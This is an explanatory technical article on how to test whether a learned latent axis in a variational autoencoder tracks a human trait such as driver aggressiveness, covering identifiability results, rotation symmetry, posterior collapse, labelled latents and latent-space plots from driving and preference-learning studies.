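# Interpreting learned representations of human intent: how to test whether a latent axis tracks a behavioural trait

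## What a latent representation of intent is, and what it means for an axis to track a trait

A latent representation is a short vector of numbers, written z, into which a machine-learning model compresses what it observes. Robots, driving systems and language models can build such vectors from people's behaviour, such as the path a driver took, the motion a user requested from a robot arm, or the answers a reader chose over others. Researchers often describe the numbers as encoding intent, style or preference. Each coordinate of z, such as z1, is a latent axis. Any straight line through the space of possible z values is a latent direction, whether or not it follows an axis.

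Training usually doesn't name the axes. Researchers name them afterwards, for example by calling z1 the aggressiveness axis after noticing that it is higher for pushy drivers than for timid ones. That name might be right, but the pattern might also have another cause. The claim "z1 tracks aggressiveness" can mean several things, which need different evidence.

### Intent, trait and preference

A self-driving car may need to infer the hidden states of other drivers. Suppose it is waiting to turn out of a side road into steady traffic, with no traffic lights or stop signs. It may wait a very long time for a clear road, but it will collide with another car if it pulls out in front of a driver who doesn't intend to slow down. So it has to estimate, from a short stretch of observed motion, which drivers will yield. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *Learning to Navigate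 Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference*. They point out that the simpler rule of going whenever the time to collision is long enough assumes that other cars hold their speed, and so ignores how drivers react to one another.

The estimate is hard because the relevant facts are inside the other driver. Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020), in *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior*, separate a driver's physical state (position, orientation, velocity) from an internal state (navigational goals, behavioural traits, a mental model of the surroundings). The driver acts on the internal state, and other road users see only the physical one. Within the internal state they distinguish what a driver is trying to do, which is intent, from what affects how the driver does it, which is trait. Turning left is an intent. Aggressiveness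 is a trait: a lasting disposition that shapes behaviour across situations. (Their own list of traits is somewhat wider and takes in fatigue and distraction, which come and go.)

Intent and trait are hard to tell apart even in the junction example. Brown and colleagues classify yielding to a merging car as an intention, while Liu and colleagues treat willingness to yield as a mark of a conservative driving style. Both readings are reasonable, since a driver may let someone in because she is generally easygoing or because she is about to turn off anyway. Her behaviour in other situations could show which explanation is right, but a single trajectory does not include any. Liu and colleagues assume that a driver's style stays fixed for a whole episode, and Morton and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, assume that z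 stays constant over a trajectory, which lasts 50 time steps in their training. The driver's intent may well stay constant over such a short period too, so a latent's constancy within one recording is only weak evidence that it represents a trait.

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes, or of ways to reach them. Driver models often express preferences as the parameters of a reward function that the driver is assumed to maximise, and Brown and colleagues count preferences among the traits. In assistive robotics, *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) distinguishes the goal a person wants the robot to reach (intent) from how the person wants it to handle the object there (preference). The same latent input conveys the goal while the robot is unsure of it, and the preferred handling once the robot is confident, so an axis can be designed to change meaning with context.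 For language models, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, treat preference as a hidden variable z of the user, which the model infers from a few choices. For example, one user might favour detailed answers and another concise ones.

One alternative to learned latents is to list the possible intents and compute a probability for each, but *Disentangled Sequence Clustering for Human Intention Inference* (2021) objects that such a list is not always feasible outside a narrow task. A learned z doesn't require a list, but it isn't guaranteed to mean anything.

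### How a variational autoencoder learns z

The main tool for learning z in these driving models is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). A VAE consists of an encoder that maps an observed behaviour to z and a decoder that maps z back to behaviour, trained together.

In Liu and colleagues' version, the input is a trajectory that records, at each time step, how far a car has moved from its starting point and how far it is from the car in front. The encoder is a recurrent network, which reads the trajectory one step at a time and updates a running summary. From the summary at the last step, it computes a mean μ and a spread σ for each latent axis (many implementations output the variance, σ², or its logarithm). These define a bell curve on each axis. Together the curves form the posterior, q(z|x), so the encoder represents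 each driver's trajectory x as a distribution over z rather than a single point.

Next the model draws a z from the cloud:

z = μ + σ × ε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution.

Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, explain why the draw takes this form. Training uses derivatives to work out how to adjust the network's weights to lower the error, and derivatives cannot pass straight through a random draw. Moving the randomness into ε makes z a smooth function of μ and σ, so the derivatives can be calculated.

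Liu and colleagues' decoder then rebuilds the trajectory one position at a time, receiving z and its own previous output at every step. Almost all the information about the trajectory must therefore come from z. Morton and Kochenderfer instead use a driving policy, which at every step receives the car's actual surroundings along with z and outputs a probability distribution over acceleration and turn rate. Because the policy already has the surroundings, z only has to supply what they don't determine. Poddar and colleagues apply the same encoder-decoder structure to preferences. Their encoder takes in several choices by one person, and their decoder is a reward model that predicts which of two options that person will pick.

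Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The reconstruction error is the distance between the original trajectory and the rebuilt one or, for a policy, how improbable the policy makes the actions the driver took. It falls when z contains the information the decoder needs. In the second term, p(z) is the prior, a distribution over z that the researcher fixes before training, usually a standard normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on every axis. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The KL weight β sets how strongly training pulls each posterior towards the prior.

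For bell curves the KL term has a simple form. Each axis contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The penalty is zero when the posterior is identical to the prior (μ = 0, σ = 1). Moving the centre to μ = 2 raises it to 2 units, and leaving the centre at 0 but narrowing the spread to σ = 0.1 raises it to about 1.8. The model is therefore penalised both for placing a driver far from the middle and for placing a driver precisely, and it will do either only where the reconstruction error falls by more than the weighted penalty. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that the term also keeps the encoder from shrinking every cloud to a point, which would turn the VAE into a plain autoencoder.

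If the weight is too large, the model can minimise the loss by making every posterior equal to the prior. Then z carries almost no information and the decoder ignores it, which is called posterior collapse. To avoid this, Morton and Kochenderfer keep the weight well below 1, raising it gradually to 0.05. Liu and colleagues set it at 5 × 10⁻⁸. The two weights are not directly comparable, because one is balanced against log-probabilities and the other against errors in position. Still, at the smaller weight, a posterior centred on μ = 2 adds only one ten-millionth to the loss, so the prior can have very little influence on where drivers are placed in the latent space.

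When the reconstruction term is a log-probability and the KL weight is 1, minimising the loss maximises a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the observed behaviour. Kingma and Welling show that the gap between the bound and the true value is the KL divergence between the encoder's posterior and the exact posterior that the decoder implies. If the decoder's errors follow a bell curve with variance τ², the log-probability becomes a squared error divided by 2τ². Multiplying the whole loss by 2τ² leaves a plain squared error and a KL weight of 2τ². Using a tiny KL weight with a squared error therefore amounts to assuming that the decoder can rebuild trajectories almost exactly.

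The loss in each of these versions has no term for aggressiveness or any other trait. A trait gets into z only because knowing it helps to rebuild the trajectory or predict the actions, and many other things help with that too.

### The aggregated posterior

Each trajectory has its own posterior. Averaging these posteriors over the dataset gives the aggregated posterior, q(z), which describes where the encoded drivers lie in the latent space. Anyone who generates new drivers by drawing z from the prior is assuming that q(z) matches the prior.

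Training indirectly pushes q(z) and the prior together. *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) derives the average of the KL term over the dataset. Rearranging that result splits it into the mismatch between q(z) and the prior, and the amount of information z carries about which trajectory was encoded. A heavier KL weight penalizes both more strongly, so it may bring q(z) closer to the prior partly by erasing the information the researcher hoped to interpret.

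In trained models the match usually remains imperfect. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes "holes", regions where the prior is dense but q(z) is nearly empty, so the decoder was trained on almost no values from them. *Matching Aggregate Posteriors in the Variational Autoencoder* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2023) also describes pockets and clusters. The GreenAI survey recommends monitoring whether q(z) has mean 0 and variance 1. This check is useful but weak, because two equally large, tight clusters of drivers at −1 and +1 would pass it while leaving a hole at 0, where the prior peaks.

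### Five things that "interpretable" can mean

Suppose a researcher has such a model and says that its latent representation captures aggressiveness. Any of the following could be the claim:

1. *Readable:* the whole of z contains enough to work out how aggressive the driver is.
2. *On one axis:* a single coordinate, say z1, carries that information.
3. *Monotone:* z1 rises steadily with aggressiveness across the whole range.
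4. *Exclusive:* z1 carries little besides aggressiveness.
5. *Used:* the decoder turns higher z1 into the behaviour that greater aggressiveness implies.

Readability is the easiest to establish. A researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the trait from z, and measures its accuracy. Because z is computed from the trajectory plus noise, it cannot contain more information about the driver than the raw trajectory does, so an accurate probe shows only that the compression has kept the trait. Accuracy also depends on the kind of probe. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) stress in *DCI-ES* that raw data may give poor predictions with a linear probe and good ones with a sufficiently flexible probe. A claim that the trait is readable is therefore incomplete unless it names the kind of probe.

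The same work describes a case where a trait is readable from the latent space without lying on one axis. Every coordinate is a linear blend of all the underlying factors and carries the same amount of information about each. A linear probe recovers every factor perfectly, but no coordinate corresponds to any one factor, and the disentanglement score that Eastwood and colleagues use is 0, its worst value. Rotating a latent space can produce such blends. Some latent direction may then track aggressiveness very well while z1 and z2 each track it badly.

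An axis can also encode a trait without increasing with it. For example, calm drivers might have low values of z1, aggressive drivers middle values and moderate drivers high values. A flexible probe could separate the three groups, but a higher z1 would not mean a more aggressive driver, and a value halfway along the axis would not mean a halfway level of aggression.

A driving example illustrates exclusivity. Suppose each driver has an aggressiveness a between 0 and 1, and each recording has a road openness r, from 0 for a queue to 1 for an empty road. Both make cars go faster. The encoder needs speed to rebuild the trajectory, and suppose training settles on z1 = a + r. On any given road, z1 rises steadily with aggressiveness, so the monotone claim holds. But a mild driver (a = 0.2) on a nearly empty road (r = 0.9) gets 1.1, while a very aggressive driver (a = 0.9) in a near-queue (r =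 0.1) gets 1.0. A self-driving car that treated z1 as aggressiveness would rank the mild driver as the riskier one to pull out in front of. If the aggressive drivers in the dataset also happened to use emptier roads, road openness would be a confound, a second variable that varies with the trait, and an axis that encoded only r would still appear to track aggressiveness.

The first four claims concern how behaviour maps to z, so they do not establish the claim of use, which concerns how the decoder maps z back to behaviour. Raising z1 in the example might make the reconstructed car faster without changing its distance from the car in front. The KL term gives some reason to expect the decoder to use whatever information z contains, since information that does not help reconstruction only adds to the loss, but this reason is weak at a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Even a decoder that uses an axis heavily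 can use it for something other than the trait it is named after.

People confuse these claims partly because "disentanglement" has several meanings. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) sets out three criteria: informativeness (how much z contains about the factors), completeness (whether a single latent variable captures each factor) and disentanglement (whether each latent variable captures at most one factor). These correspond to the readable, one-axis and exclusive claims, respectively. According to that paper, researchers also use "disentanglement" loosely for all three together. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) mentions other definitions, under which a change in one latent dimension should affect only one factor. Those are closer to a claim about the decoder. When a report calls a model "disentangled",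 readers can't tell from that word alone which of these properties the researchers tested.

### Why the true trait usually comes from a simulator

Checking any of the five claims requires comparing z with the trait's true value, called the ground-truth label. Labels for real drivers are expensive, and Liu and colleagues observe that most real driving datasets have none. They add that people and cultures define traits differently, so hand-assigned labels will probably be noisy and inconsistent.

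One way around the problem is to compute substitute labels. *LAP* (2025), which presents a planner for autonomous driving, sorts 100,000 recorded trajectories into ten clusters and treats each trajectory's cluster as its intent. These labels come from the same kind of data that the encoder compresses, so agreement between them and z would show that z preserves the shape of the motion, but it would not show what any driver was trying to do.

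Simulators avoid this problem because the researcher sets the trait before the driving starts. Both driving studies above use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that determines a car's acceleration from its own speed, the gap to the car ahead and the difference in speed between them. It has five adjustable parameters, including desired speed and minimum gap. Morton and Kochenderfer define four driver classes by their parameter settings. Their "tailgater" follows as closely as their "aggressive" driver but has half the desired speed, and their "speeder" has the same desired speed as the aggressive driver but keeps a long gap. The model is trained without these class labels, and the researcher compares them with z afterwards.

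The label is then exact, but it describes only the simulator's settings. In the simulation of Liu and colleagues, a conservative driver has a desired speed of 2.4 metres per second, keeps a gap of 0.5 to 0.7 metres, and yields when the self-driving car moves in front. An aggressive driver has a desired speed of 3 metres per second, keeps a gap of 0.3 to 0.5 metres, and does not yield. The trajectories that train the VAE come from runs without the self-driving car, so no driver in them can yield to it, and the encoder can pick up only gaps and speeds. These predict yielding at the junction because the simulator's designers set all three according to driver type. The simulation cannot show whether they go together as neatly in real drivers.

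## What mathematics says about learning a trait without labels

Even if z contains all the information about a driver's aggressiveness, training without labels does not guarantee that any single axis of z tracks it. This is because the model has a symmetry, which an example with two hidden traits is enough to show.

### The same model, turned by 45 degrees

Suppose drivers differ in only two ways: aggressiveness a, which sets how closely they follow the car in front, and speed preference s. Across the population, a and s are independent standard normals. One VAE happens to learn the latent vector (a, s), so each axis is a trait. Another learns

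z1 = (a − s)/√2 and z2 = (a + s)/√2,

which is the same latent space turned by 45 degrees.

The rotated model fits the prior just as well, because z1 and z2 are again independent standard normals. It also fits the data just as well, because its decoder can undo the rotation, with a = (z1 + z2)/√2 and s = (z2 − z1)/√2, and then apply the unrotated decoder. Every trajectory therefore has the same probability under both models, so no amount of driving data can distinguish them.

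The two models are very different, though, for anyone who wants to interpret individual axes. In the rotated model, z1 and z2 each correlate 0.71 with a, so each alone explains half of its variance. A driver who is both aggressive and fast (a = 1, s = 1) gets z1 = 0, the same as an average driver. A linear probe that uses both axes still perfectly recovers a in either model. Rotating by any angle θ fits the data equally well and gives axes whose correlations with a have size cos θ and sin θ.

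A researcher wouldn't see anything wrong with the rotated axes, either. Drivers with high z2 follow closely and like to go fast, which matches Morton and Kochenderfer's "aggressive" class. Drivers with high z1 follow closely at low speed, like their "tailgater" class, and drivers with low z1 resemble their "speeder" class. Both pairs of axes can be given sensible names, so a sensible name is poor evidence that an axis matches the trait behind the data.

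Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A model is identifiable if only one setting of its parameters can produce a given distribution of observed data, perhaps ignoring harmless changes such as swapping two axes or flipping a sign. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, point out that VAE training only aims to match the distribution of the observed data. They prove that the latent variables remain unidentifiable under any prior that doesn't depend on a further observed variable.

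### The impossibility theorem

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) showed that the difficulty of learning a trait without labels remains even if the prior is not a bell curve, which looks the same from every angle. Using a uniform prior over a square, whose corners move when it is turned, doesn't help.

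The theorem covers any latent vector z with at least two coordinates whose density is a product of one density per coordinate, which makes the coordinates independent. For every such distribution, infinitely many one-to-one maps f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, while making each coordinate of f(z) depend on every coordinate of z almost everywhere. In the paper's terms, z and f(z) are completely entangled.

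The proof builds f in four steps:

1. Replace each coordinate by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard normal.
3. Rotate, using a matrix with no zero entries, so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distribution.

A driver at the 84th percentile of aggressiveness and the 50th of speed preference gets the values 1 and 0 in step 2. The 45-degree rotation changes these to 0.71 and 0.71, and converting back puts the driver at the 76th percentile on both new axes. Across all drivers, the new percentiles are uniform and independent, as the old ones were. Infinitely many matrices would work in step 3.

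Suppose some method finds a representation that separates a and s perfectly. The theorem implies that there is another possible world in which the real factors are f(a, s) and the observations are exactly the same. Because the method uses only the observations, it must return the same representation in both worlds, and that representation is entangled in at least one of them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that infinite data would not change this.

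The theorem is about arbitrary data. Real data may have structure that some training methods happen to exploit, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that success needs an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some solutions over others, that suits the dataset. They also trained more than 12,000 models and could not reliably identify the well-disentangled ones without labels. So a researcher who claims to have found the aggressiveness axis by training without labels should explain which bias made this possible and why that bias should favour aggressiveness.

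### Real VAEs do prefer some axes

The best-understood candidate for such a bias is a simplification in the encoder. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) confirm that with a standard normal prior, neither the likelihood nor the usual lower bound on it changes when encoder and decoder rotate together. But a standard encoder can't rotate freely, because it outputs one spread σ per axis and adds independent noise on each (a diagonal posterior). It therefore can't represent a cloud that is long and thin along a diagonal. Rolínek and colleagues assume that designers chose this restriction for computational convenience, hence the "by accident" in the title.

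The restriction matters because noise in z becomes error in the reconstruction, and the KL term charges for reducing the noise. In their worked example, a linear decoder turns two latents, x and y, into three outputs. A unit change in x moves the outputs by 4, −3 and 5, and a unit change in y moves them by 1, 1 and −1. Adding up the squares, the expected error from noise is

50σx² + 3σy².

When the spreads are small, the KL penalty for precision depends almost entirely on the product σxσy. For a fixed product, the error is lowest when x is precise and y is noisy, and it equals 24.5 times the product. After a 45-degree rotation, the two coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5. Both latents now affect the error about equally, so letting either one be noisy helps little. The lowest error rises to 52.4 times the product, so the loss does distinguish between rotations.

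In the best rotation, the latent axes move the output in perpendicular directions. Rolínek and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of the loss, and for nonlinear decoders it holds locally, around each data point. In the linear case, the result is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the next most variation, and so on.

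Their experiments support the account. On dSprites, a dataset of images of simple shapes, a β-VAE (a VAE with an adjustable KL weight) scored 0.33 on a disentanglement measure that runs from 0 to 1. When they let the encoder tilt its clouds, the score fell to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. On a synthetic dataset with linear structure, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.71.

This answers the claim that a VAE's axes are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are traits, because the directions in which behaviour varies most need not be the directions in which people differ psychologically. Suppose each recording consists of a speed and a gap to the car in front. One unit of aggressiveness (a) raises speed by 1 and shrinks the gap by 1, while one unit of speed preference (s) raises speed by 1 and doesn't change the gap. Because both traits raise speed, their effects are not perpendicular,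 so PCA's perpendicular axes cannot match both. Its leading axis is 0.85a + 0.53s, which correlates 0.85 with aggressiveness.

Even that correlation depends on the unit used for gaps. If the researcher records gaps in a unit three times smaller, the numbers triple, gaps dominate the squared error, and the correlation rises to 0.99. In a unit three times larger, it falls to 0.73, hardly better than the 45-degree mixture. The drivers are the same in all three cases, but the unit changes how much gaps count in the reconstruction error.

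The preference for particular axes can also vanish if two traits have equally large effects at right angles, because every rotation of them is then equally good. It may also be very weak at a KL weight as small as the one Liu and colleagues used, because so small a weight barely penalises precise encoding. Rolínek and colleagues say that their argument may need a suitable weight to apply. If road openness or traffic density varies more than temperament does, the leading axis will mostly encode the road or traffic.

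### What an extra variable can fix

A more principled remedy is to observe something besides the behaviour. Nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA) is the problem of recovering independent sources from a nonlinear mixture of them. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) proved that latent variables can become identifiable given an auxiliary variable, such as the time index, the history of the series or other side information. Khemakhem and colleagues extended the idea to VAEs by replacing the fixed prior with one that depends on the auxiliary variable.

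To see why it works, suppose that a and s both have a standard deviation of 1 in one region, while aggressiveness has a standard deviation of 2 in another. The true axes are independent in both regions, but the rotated axes are independent only in the first and have a correlation of 0.6 in the second. A model that requires independence within every region can therefore rule out the rotation. If the second region differed only in its average aggressiveness, the rotated axes would stay independent there and the model could not rule them out. Khemakhem and colleagues prove more generally that no method can rule out rotations when the latents are normally distributed and only their means shift.

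Their positive result requires the latents to be independent of each other at each value of the auxiliary variable. The decoder must be injective, meaning that different latent values never produce the same noise-free behaviour. The auxiliary variable must also take enough values with sufficiently varied effects. For n latents, each described by k statistics, the theorem requires nk + 1 distinct values, so two latents whose means and variances both change need five. Under these conditions and some smoothness assumptions, the model recovers the true latents up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. In a simulation with 40 time segments of 1,000 samples each, the model's latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true sources after matching, while an ordinary VAE and two variants failed to recover the sources.

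Driving data do not easily meet these conditions. A trait is by definition nearly constant within one driver. If driver identity is the auxiliary variable, and drivers have different usual levels but similar day-to-day scatter around them, only the means shift, which is the exception. Identity would help if some drivers were also more erratic than others. Using time of day or type of road instead conflicts with another assumption, that the auxiliary variable affects behaviour only through the latents. A motorway makes everyone faster, whatever their temperament, so the decoder would need to receive the road conditions separately.

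Injectivity is also hard to satisfy. Drivers on an empty road have no following distance, so recordings made there can't reveal a trait that shows only in following distance. Similarly, recordings made in a queue can't reveal a driver's desired speed.

The theory also has a gap for preference models that learn from choices between two options, such as that of Poddar and colleagues. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their result covered discrete observations such as these, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that something similar may hold.

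### Results from 2026

Recent work has mostly clarified what identifiability requires. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the guarantees for auxiliary variables hold only as the sample grows without limit, so a researcher can't use them to determine whether 500 recorded drivers are enough or 50,000 are needed.

*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) uses the person's identity differently. Its example is a video of a television that keeps changing channel. The video alone doesn't show whether the television is faulty or an unseen viewer has the remote. If the channel changes equally often whoever is watching, the television is probably the cause. If the rate varies from viewer to viewer, the viewers must be changing the channel, provided that they can affect the television only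 through the remote.

Schur proves that such data can identify both the hidden actions and each person's probability of choosing them, except for which label belongs to which action. A small amount of labelled data can then settle the labels. One demonstrator is not enough in general. The proof requires a known number of discrete actions, at least as many demonstrators as actions, and people who differ enough in what they do in each situation. Everyone must also face the same dynamics, and identity must affect the next observation only through the chosen action. Drivers in their own cars would break that last condition, because the same pedal press moves a sports car and a loaded van differently. A study in which everyone drives the same simulated car would come much closer to meeting it. Even then, the theorem covers only what people do moment by moment, and researchers would still have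 to derive a lasting trait from those actions.

Statisticians have reached similar conclusions about models in which a table of coefficients links latent variables to observed responses. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) shows that exact identifiability fails for almost all parameter values if the distribution of the latents is flexible. Fixing any finite number of the distribution's moments, such as its mean and variance, does not restore identifiability. Even the number of latents can be ambiguous when one of them only weakly affects the responses, as a trait that barely shows in people's driving would.

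*Statistical analysis of block structured latent variable models* (2026) obtains identifiability up to sign by specifying a block structure for the latent factors in advance. For driving, that could mean declaring which measurements belong together, such as all those of following distance. Researchers then fix the signs by deciding that certain items should rise or fall with a factor, often based on how they interpret the factor. This is a good way to build a model, but the result can't be cited as independent support for the interpretation, because the interpretation was used to produce it.

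### Defining the axis in advance

If researchers have to supply the interpretation anyway, they can do so explicitly by training an axis to match a label. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022) did this in *TAE* for a model that generates and predicts vehicle paths. Its latent space has three numbers for intention (go forward, left or right), one for aggressiveness and six for everything else.

One method measures aggressiveness by time headway, the time between two successive vehicles passing the same point, and treats a shorter headway as more aggressive. Headway can only be measured for vehicles with another close in front, so only some recordings are labelled. For those, training penalises the squared difference between the aggressiveness latent and the measured headway. For the rest, a second network pushes the latent towards a log-normal distribution, which fitted the headways in Argoverse,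 a dataset of real urban driving, better than the other distributions tried.

On held-out data, the model classified intention correctly 89.16% of the time, though more than 60% of the scenarios were "forward". Its mean squared error on headway was 0.36 s². Headway in the dataset has a standard deviation of 0.96 s, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 0.92 s². The axis therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the variance in headway, which is useful but far from precise.

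In preliminary tests the model generated rather similar trajectories even with the labelled latents in place, so Jiao and colleagues added a loss that rewards diversity, partly to give aggressiveness more influence over the decoder's output. They then varied aggressiveness and counted risky scenes, those in which two vehicles came within half a metre of each other. Raising aggressiveness by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 increased the count by 8.4%, 65.9% and 227.5%. Lowering it by 1, 2 and 3 reduced the count by 6.0%, 10.8% and 10.0%, so the effect levels off on the cautious side. The other car in each scene kept to its recorded path and could not brake or swerve, which probably inflates the increases.

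Labels largely remove the rotation problem for this axis. It is still unclear whether headway measures aggressiveness, and Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that how to measure aggressiveness is an open question. Dense traffic shortens everyone's headway, so a patient driver in rush hour can score as aggressive. Their loss also does nothing to keep information about headway out of the other six numbers, so those numbers may encode the trait too.

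*Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration* (Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2018) lets the user choose the concepts. In the experiments, a person sorts objects on a table while a robot system collects images of them with labels such as "red" or "blue". The model is a β-VAE with one simple classifier per concept, and each classifier takes as input a single latent axis that no other classifier can use. If the colour classifier receives only z1, the encoder has to represent colour on that axis for the classifier to predict it.

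On their simulated shapes, the model recognised blue and red with F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The same model trained without labels scored 0.05 and 0.37. That comparison is partly unfair, because they assigned each concept an axis beforehand and nothing in training without labels ties a concept to its assigned axis. Their separate alignment test is better evidence, because it showed different labels of one concept lining up with different axes in the unlabelled model. A version trained on labels alone, with no reconstruction, also aligned its axes well. It was much worse at recognising unfamiliar colours (0.29 against 0.87) but better at recognising unfamiliar shapes (0.67 against 0.34).

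All of this concerns objects, and people disagree more often about whether a driver is aggressive than about whether a ball is red. Hristov and colleagues also observe that their method learns different representations of the same data when the user supplies different symbols. If the user had asked for "tailgater versus speeder", the method would have learned that axis instead.

### When z means nothing at all

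A rotated latent space still contains the trait. After posterior collapse the trait is gone, because every driver's posterior equals the prior.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove that posterior collapse, where the posterior equals the prior, happens exactly when the likelihood of the data is the same for every value of z. The proof follows from Bayes' rule. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so it equals the prior if and only if the likelihood doesn't vary with z. Similarly, near-collapse corresponds to a likelihood that is almost flat in z.

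Wang and colleagues show that collapse can occur even with exact inference and no optimisation trouble. Researchers had blamed it on flexible neural networks, on the approximations in VAE training, or on optimisers that get stuck in poor solutions. Wang and colleagues accept that an overly restrictive encoder can cause collapse by itself. Their example uses 5,000 data points from two well-separated clusters and a model with a two-valued latent and a very flexible decoder. One best-fitting solution assigns each latent value to a different cluster. In another, which fits equally well, each latent value generates the entire dataset, so the latent carries no information about which cluster a point came from.

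A driving policy like the one Morton and Kochenderfer trained can fail in the same way. If the car's current speed and the gap ahead already reveal the driver's style, a flexible policy can predict the next action without using z.

Wang and colleagues prevent collapse by using a decoder that is injective by construction, so different values of z always give different distributions of behaviour. This doesn't rule out rotation, because an injective decoder that first rotates its input is still injective. A researcher who has shown that z is informative therefore hasn't shown anything about z1 in particular.

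### One behaviour, many intents

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even if z described a driver's behaviour completely, it would not reveal what the driver wants without further assumptions.

An observer with perfect knowledge of a person's policy knows what the person would do in every situation. The policy can be split into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is simple, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed policy.

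Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such absurd planners. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Describing a person who wants nothing and just follows the policy takes little more code than the policy itself. The same is true of a person who gets a reward for each action actually taken and greedily collects it, or one who hates each of those actions and plans as badly as possible. A sensible account of human wants and biases is probably longer than any of these, and reversing both the wants and the planning gives another explanation of about the same length. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

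A driver who follows two metres behind another car may be trying to intimidate, may be late, or may misjudge distances and believe the gap is safe. If the misjudgement is consistent, it will affect every recording, so collecting more won't expose it. Many methods for inferring rewards assume that people act optimally apart from random slips, so they would treat this driver's short gaps as a preference.

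Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing piece a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about a person's wants or rationality that observation alone can't supply. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree on when somebody is behaving irrationally. This matters more for a latent axis when its name implies more than behaviour. Behavioural data can confirm a label like "keeps short headways", but "aggressive" usually implies a motive too, so the researcher has to state an assumption about motive and defend it.

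## Plots of latents coloured by known labels

Theory can't guarantee that a trained model encodes a trait along one axis, so researchers usually check with a plot. They run the encoder on recordings not used in training, plot each recording as a point at its value of z, and colour the point by the true value of the trait. They then look for separate clusters if the trait comes in a few classes, or a gradient of colour if it varies continuously.

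*Latent Space Cartography* (Liu, Jun and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 78 papers that used latent spaces. Of the 54 papers on generative models such as VAEs, 20 plotted the distribution of latent vectors. The plots in this literature were typically static and ad hoc, so readers could see only the colouring the researcher chose.

A plot of posterior means can mislead even before anyone adds colour, because it leaves out the spreads. Suppose a model has nearly collapsed, so that aggressive drivers have means near +0.05, conservative drivers have means near −0.05, and every σ is about 1. Plotting software will scale the axes to fit the means, and the two groups will look perfectly separate. But someone given a z drawn from one of these posteriors could guess the driver's class correctly only 52% of the time. Plotting random draws instead of means would show the overlap.

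### Two clusters at a T-junction

Liu and colleagues generated about 696,000 trajectories in their simulated T-junction, trained on two thirds of them and tested on the rest. The cars drove in two opposite lanes and never turned or changed lane. Liu's team rotated all the trajectories to point the same way, a sensible step that ruled out direction of travel as a rival explanation for patterns in z. Their z has two numbers, so a flat plot shows the whole latent space.

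In the plot, the aggressive and conservative drivers form two clusters with some overlap. To measure the separation, the team trained a linear classifier to predict the class from z, and it classified 98.08% of the test trajectories correctly. With latents from Morton and Kochenderfer's method, the same kind of classifier got 60.22% right. Guessing would get 50% right if the two classes were equally common.

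Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the decoder. Morton and Kochenderfer's policy predicts one action at a time, so the encoder gains more from representing short-lived features such as acceleration than from representing lasting style. The clusters in the plot of those latents separate cars at a steady speed from cars that are slowing down. The comparison may be harsh on the original method, though, because Liu and colleagues rebuilt it with their own encoder and a much smaller KL weight. Morton and Kochenderfer had published their own plot of four driver classes.

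The study should also have reported the same classifier's score on simple averages, such as each car's mean speed and mean gap, for comparison with the 98.08%. The simulator's gap ranges for the two classes meet at half a metre. If the recorded gaps stay within those ranges, a single threshold at half a metre sorts nearly every driver correctly without a neural network.

The plot also contains structure that the two colours don't show. Liu and colleagues described eight of the trajectories. Cars whose leader had driven out of the simulated area lie in fan-shaped fringes around the two clusters. In the middle of each cluster, faster cars lie towards the lower left and slower ones towards the upper right. The overlap between the clusters contains very short trajectories and ones with ambiguous gaps.

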